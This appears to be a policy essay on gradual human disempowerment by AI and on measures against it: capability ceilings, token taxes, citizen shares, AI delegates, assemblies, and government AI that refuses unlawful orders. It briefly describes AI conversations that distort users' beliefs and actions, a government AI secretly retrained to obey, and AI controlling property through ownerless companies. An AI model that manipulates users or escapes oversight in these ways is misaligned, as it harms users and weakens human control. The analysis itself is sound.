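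Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, though he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements could reasonably be read as supporting handover.

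It is also unclear how many people in the field support handover. Williams cites Teslo's estimate of 30–40% of the AI safety community, which did not come from a survey.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of such systems. He thinks every alternative to handing them control is at least as bad, except not building them.

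Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger still chooses where to go, but it is harder to apply to government. An AI system that drafts a national budget is completing a task, but it is also choosing which hospitals get money. Legislators are still governing if they can understand the draft, change it and write another without the system. If they can only approve it, the system has taken over much of the decision, even though people still have the final vote by law.

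## Measures proposed to keep decisions and resources in human hands

The many possible measures against gradual disempowerment include limiting what people can hand over to AI, giving people money or shares, giving citizens more say, and tracking how much influence people still have. For example, legislators could be required to write part of each budget without AI so that they keep the skills to do it. Few of these measures are law yet, and any that become law will need defenders long after the people who wrote them have moved on.

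| Measure | How far it had got by December 2026 | Who might defend it in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that only a person may make | Law in a few fields | Professions whose work it protects |
| Ban on AI systems owning property | Largely the law already | Human owners |
| Limits on AI capability | Proposals from AI companies | Leaders who fear losing control |
| Taxes on AI use | Proposals | Finance ministries |
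| Public or individual stakes in AI firms | Related funds and shareholdings exist | Voters who receive the income |
| AI delegates for citizens | Small experiments | Users, and companies that sell them |
| Citizens' assemblies | Tried in many countries | Campaigners, but few powerful groups |
| Government AI that must refuse unlawful orders | An idea | Courts and opposition parties |
| Indicators of human influence | Partial statistics | Researchers and statistical offices |

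### Decisions that only people may make

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's autonomy in some fields. Under one such law, in force in California since 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse insurance cover on the grounds that a treatment is medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill, so the rule has an organised defender.

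The easiest way to get around a rule that reserves a decision for a person is to have that person sign off with little review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours and cost $7.5 million at $150 an hour. If a law reserves a decision for a doctor but doesn't say what the doctor must check, the insurer has a strong financial reason to have doctors spend seconds on each claim rather than minutes.

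In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes that people deliberate on the most important government decisions even if AI would decide better, because institutions that stop deliberating lose the ability to do it. Sahoo also proposes giving bodies that work on long-term risks budgets that only a supermajority could change. Human deliberation would make decisions slower and sometimes worse, and a government couldn't use the protected money in an emergency.

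In Sahoo's simulation, weaker safeguards, such as better ways to contest decisions, delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These timelines are too speculative to plan around. The idea that people need practice is better supported, since radiologists, pilots and other experts can struggle when they have to correct or replace a machine.

### Keeping property in human hands

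Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. An AI system that could own property might save its earnings, buy companies and eventually outbid people for land. Courts generally treat AI as property, so it cannot own anything. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it legal personhood, and Delaware requires company directors to be human.

A ban on AI systems owning property has few drawbacks today, and human owners have an obvious reason to defend it. But an AI system could control property without owning it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American company, bind it to follow an algorithm's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would let such a company continue. More simply, a human director could stay and approve whatever the system recommends, which a ban on ownership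 would not prevent.

### A ceiling on capability

In their November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI can exceed human ability. They argued that even if an AI system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. AI companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

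A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a measure for setting a limit on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A language model predicts the next fragment of a text by giving each possible fragment a probability. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

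OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a small difference in where companies set the limit could matter a lot.

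Governments could limit computing power instead, but companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason, while doubting that it is exactly the right measure.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published loss figures for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o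 and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

A cap on loss would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. At a fixed perplexity, these models improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced models behaved the same way, a capability that was five years away would take almost ten years to arrive (roughly seven to fourteen). Ivanov is unsure that they would, and companies under a cap would try harder to improve models in other ways.

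Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare because each company tests on its own code. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could run one shared test, but someone would need the power to stop a company that failed it.

The leaders of AI companies have some of the same self-interest that makes presidents keep control of nuclear weapons, since a system they cannot control threatens their authority. But waiting puts them at a disadvantage against competitors. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its top models in September came at "a real competitive cost". If their successors valued market share more, a voluntary limit might not last twenty years.

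### Why costly restrictions are hard to keep

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try harder to evade a restriction when complying means giving up more value. Suppose a company would save $2 million a year by skipping a required human review. A regulator catches one offender in ten each year and fines it $30 million, so the expected fine is $3 million a year and complying is more profitable. If AI then improves so that skipping the review saves $20 million a year, the same expected fine no longer makes complying worthwhile.

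The rule would keep working only if legislators raised the fine above $200 million or the regulator caught more than two-thirds of offenders. Fines based on turnover stay effective longer than fixed ones because they rise with a company's revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation of its AI safety law could soon be too small to matter to a large company.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, though useful while people develop something more robust. Their objection is strongest against a low ceiling on capability, which could cost companies and customers a great deal, and much weaker against a ban on AI ownership. Cheap restrictions can still matter, as the coded locks on nuclear weapons do.

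### A tax on AI use

AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax these charges in the country where the customer lives. If a family in Greece spent €300 a year on an American AI service, a 10% tax would bring the Greek government €30, even if the company ran its computers in Ireland and recorded its profits in Bermuda.

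The case for a new tax rests partly on how little governments could raise from wages if AI did most of the work. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the economy:

maximum revenue = L ÷ (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of income, and ε describes how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60% of income, the maximum is about 46% of the economy. If labour's share falls to 10%, the maximum is less than 10%.

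A token tax might not replace much of that revenue. Suppose a bookkeeper pays €12,000 a year in tax, and a firm replaces them with AI that costs €5,000 a year. A 10% tax on the AI would raise only €500, and making up the loss would require a 240% rate. The firm might not pay even the €500, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. This exemption avoids taxing the same product at several stages, but a company that replaces its staff with AI may not owe the tax that a family pays to chat with an AI system.

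Falling prices could also reduce the revenue from a token tax. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would be steadier than a tax on computation. If a model became twice as efficient, a computation tax would raise half as much for the same work, while the number of tokens would stay the same. This argument works for a fixed charge per token, but their example is a percentage of the price. If the company passed on the saving by halving its price, that tax would also raise half as much.

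Companies could also under-report tokens, especially those a model uses for hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and as a last resort inspectors would get access to the model itself. Irwin and colleagues say the first two methods haven't been worked out yet, so governments would currently need full access to the model. A firm could avoid the tax altogether by running a downloadable model on its own computers. To prevent this, governments might have to track advanced chips worldwide, which would be expensive and intrusive.

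A token tax would have a good chance of lasting once a finance ministry relied on the money. Passing one may be harder. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies just before the first payments were due, after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries, such as the EU, would be harder to pressure.

### Shares in AI companies

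People who own shares in an AI company have a claim on its profits even if nobody needs their work. In 2021 Altman proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all adults. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22% of a company after ten years and 40% after twenty. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and companies might move abroad to avoid it.

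Public funds in Alaska and Norway have lasted for decades, but owning shares does not guarantee control. When the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

Individual shares would be harder for a government to take back, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership became concentrated within a few years.

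Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, suggests giving everyone a share of computing power that they can use but never sell, just as people cannot sell themselves into slavery. Citizens could use it to run their own AI systems, earn money or check what their government is doing. The scheme would require a huge amount of energy, which Fisher hopes robots will supply by covering the Moon with solar panels. Whoever ran the data centres could still slow or cut off people's access. The ban on sales would also be hard to enforce, because someone could agree to run a company's work on their share for a monthly fee.

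### Whether payments make people dependent

As Kulveit and colleagues warn, a government that pays everyone's income gains leverage over its citizens. Suppose a state pays 10 million adults €15,000 a year each. A cut to €12,000 would save it €30 billion a year, and people without wages would have little to fall back on. A government that could choose whom to pay could also threaten individual critics.

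Equal payments to everyone would make that threat harder to carry out. Shares held in people's own names would protect them further, because the government would have to seize property rather than just cut the next year's budget. People would still need courts to protect that property.

People can depend on the state and still have political power. Many pensioners live mainly on state payments and no longer work, yet governments are often afraid to cut pensions because older people vote in large numbers. But pensioners live in countries that still need the work of most other citizens, so their success does not show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Without redistribution, people with no wages or property might depend on charity, which is worse than depending on the state.

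### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent individual people and keep up with faster, AI-driven competition. A delegate might read every planning application in a person's town, object to those that would affect that person, and negotiate with other people's delegates.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each to test how well AI could imitate individuals. They gave each interview to an AI agent, which then answered survey questions as that person. The agents matched about 69% of people's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers. On a 20-question ballot, an agent with 69% accuracy would disagree with the person it represented about six times. Better models have probably narrowed the gap.

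Delegates' mistakes would mostly cancel out across a country if they were random, but not if they favored the same side. If voters were evenly split and a bias in one popular product moved 2% of all votes from one side to the other, the result would be 52 to 48. The company that made the delegates could then influence elections without persuading anyone. Letting delegates advise people but not vote on their behalf would reduce this danger, though not for people who always followed the advice.

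### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence on an issue and recommend what to do. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters supported repealing it. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or rejected many of them.

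Assemblies cost money and take up people's time. Fisher expects people to have much more free time if AI takes their jobs, and thinks AI could organise assemblies on a huge scale. Random selection makes members hard to bribe in advance, as it did in Venice. But whoever chooses the experts and summarises the evidence can still steer the members, and AI systems could increasingly do that work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving people more direct power over the state could leave it more exposed to harmful cultural influences.

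An assembly that only gives advice has no way to sanction politicians who ignore it. The right to force a referendum would give it one, though governing parties would have a reason to resist granting that right.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in 2023, OpenAI called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in 2026 would be set by agreement between companies. A public assembly would be one way to give the public the role that OpenAI described in 2023.

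### Government AI that refuses unlawful orders

American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and a president who wants to persecute opponents needs officials willing to help. Fisher fears that automation will remove this restraint and proposes that the law require government AI systems to refuse unconstitutional orders. Congress would also have its own AI systems, with computing power equal to that of the president's administration, to monitor the administration's systems. If the monitoring found something suspicious, a small committee of legislators would investigate. As a sanction, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the administration's computing.

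Some refusals would be mistakes. If government systems received a million orders a day and wrongly refused one in a thousand, people would have to sort out 1,000 refusals daily. Judges also disagree about what the US constitution allows, and an AI system that settled those disputes would be taking over their job. A duty to refuse only orders that are clear violations, like the duty soldiers have, would avoid much of both problems.

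Fisher also describes two ways to get around the rule. In one story, a president calls a political rival a terrorist and has a foreign government's AI fabricate the evidence. In the other, a general complains about refusals, and a few employees of the AI company secretly retrain the system to obey. To guard against such retraining, Fisher proposes constant audits by several independent AI systems, starting before AI takes over AI development. The audits would help less if the auditing systems shared blind spots.

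Opposition parties and judges whose rulings a president might ignore would have a strong reason to defend the duty to refuse. Legislators from the president's own party might not have such a reason, and they would often have the votes to weaken the duty.

### Measuring how much influence people have left

The most familiar indicator is labour's share of income. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

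The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a different dataset, which also counts self-employed people's work, so the two figures do not show a ten-point fall. Employees' share began to decline decades before modern AI, and a further fall would not prove that AI was the cause. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

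Counting decisions made without human review would come closer to measuring control. The EU already requires online platforms to report whether they used automation when they removed a post or suspended an account. A similar rule could cover loans, hiring and public benefits. But a company could report a decision as human-reviewed even if a clerk spent only one second on it. Planting errors in the cases reviewers check would expose this. If reviewers at one bank caught 90% of the errors and those at another caught 10%, only the first bank would have much human control, regardless of what the two banks reported.

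In the 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and about one in 6,000 showed a severe risk of distorted actions. These figures mostly reflect potential harm, because the researchers could not see what people did afterwards.

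These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trained its models only to please users might make the problem worse. Anthropic holds the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the study unless it gives them access. A legal duty to publish such figures would stop a company from quietly ending the research after a bad result.

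An indicator does not restrain anyone by itself, but a legislature could give it some force by agreeing in advance that a certain result, such as labour's share falling below 45%, would trigger a vote on higher payments to citizens. A government that disliked the result would then have a reason to change how it calculated the figure, so an independent statistical office would need to control the method.

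### When other countries do not follow

Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence. Military competition makes restraint even harder, because a government willing to accept slower growth may still be unwilling to accept a weaker army.

This affects some measures more than others. Ireland could hold citizens' assemblies whatever China did, and a legislature could give itself better AI advisers without its rivals' agreement. A ceiling on AI capability needs almost every leading developer to take part. If five companies agreed to one and each had a 95% chance of keeping to it in a given year, the chance that all five kept to it would be 77% for the first year and 8% for ten years. One defection would probably lead the others to abandon the ceiling too.

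Countries would have to agree on what to limit, allow inspections and make cheating less attractive than complying. Advanced chips are easier to inspect than software, because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But a country could fear that inspectors would steal its companies' secrets. Competition law often forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so governments might also have to authorise an agreement between AI companies.

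The global minimum tax on large companies shows one way to deal with a country that refuses to join an international agreement. If a company pays less than 15% in one country, others can collect the difference, so a country gains little by undercutting the rest. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the system. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out many of the companies it most needed to cover.
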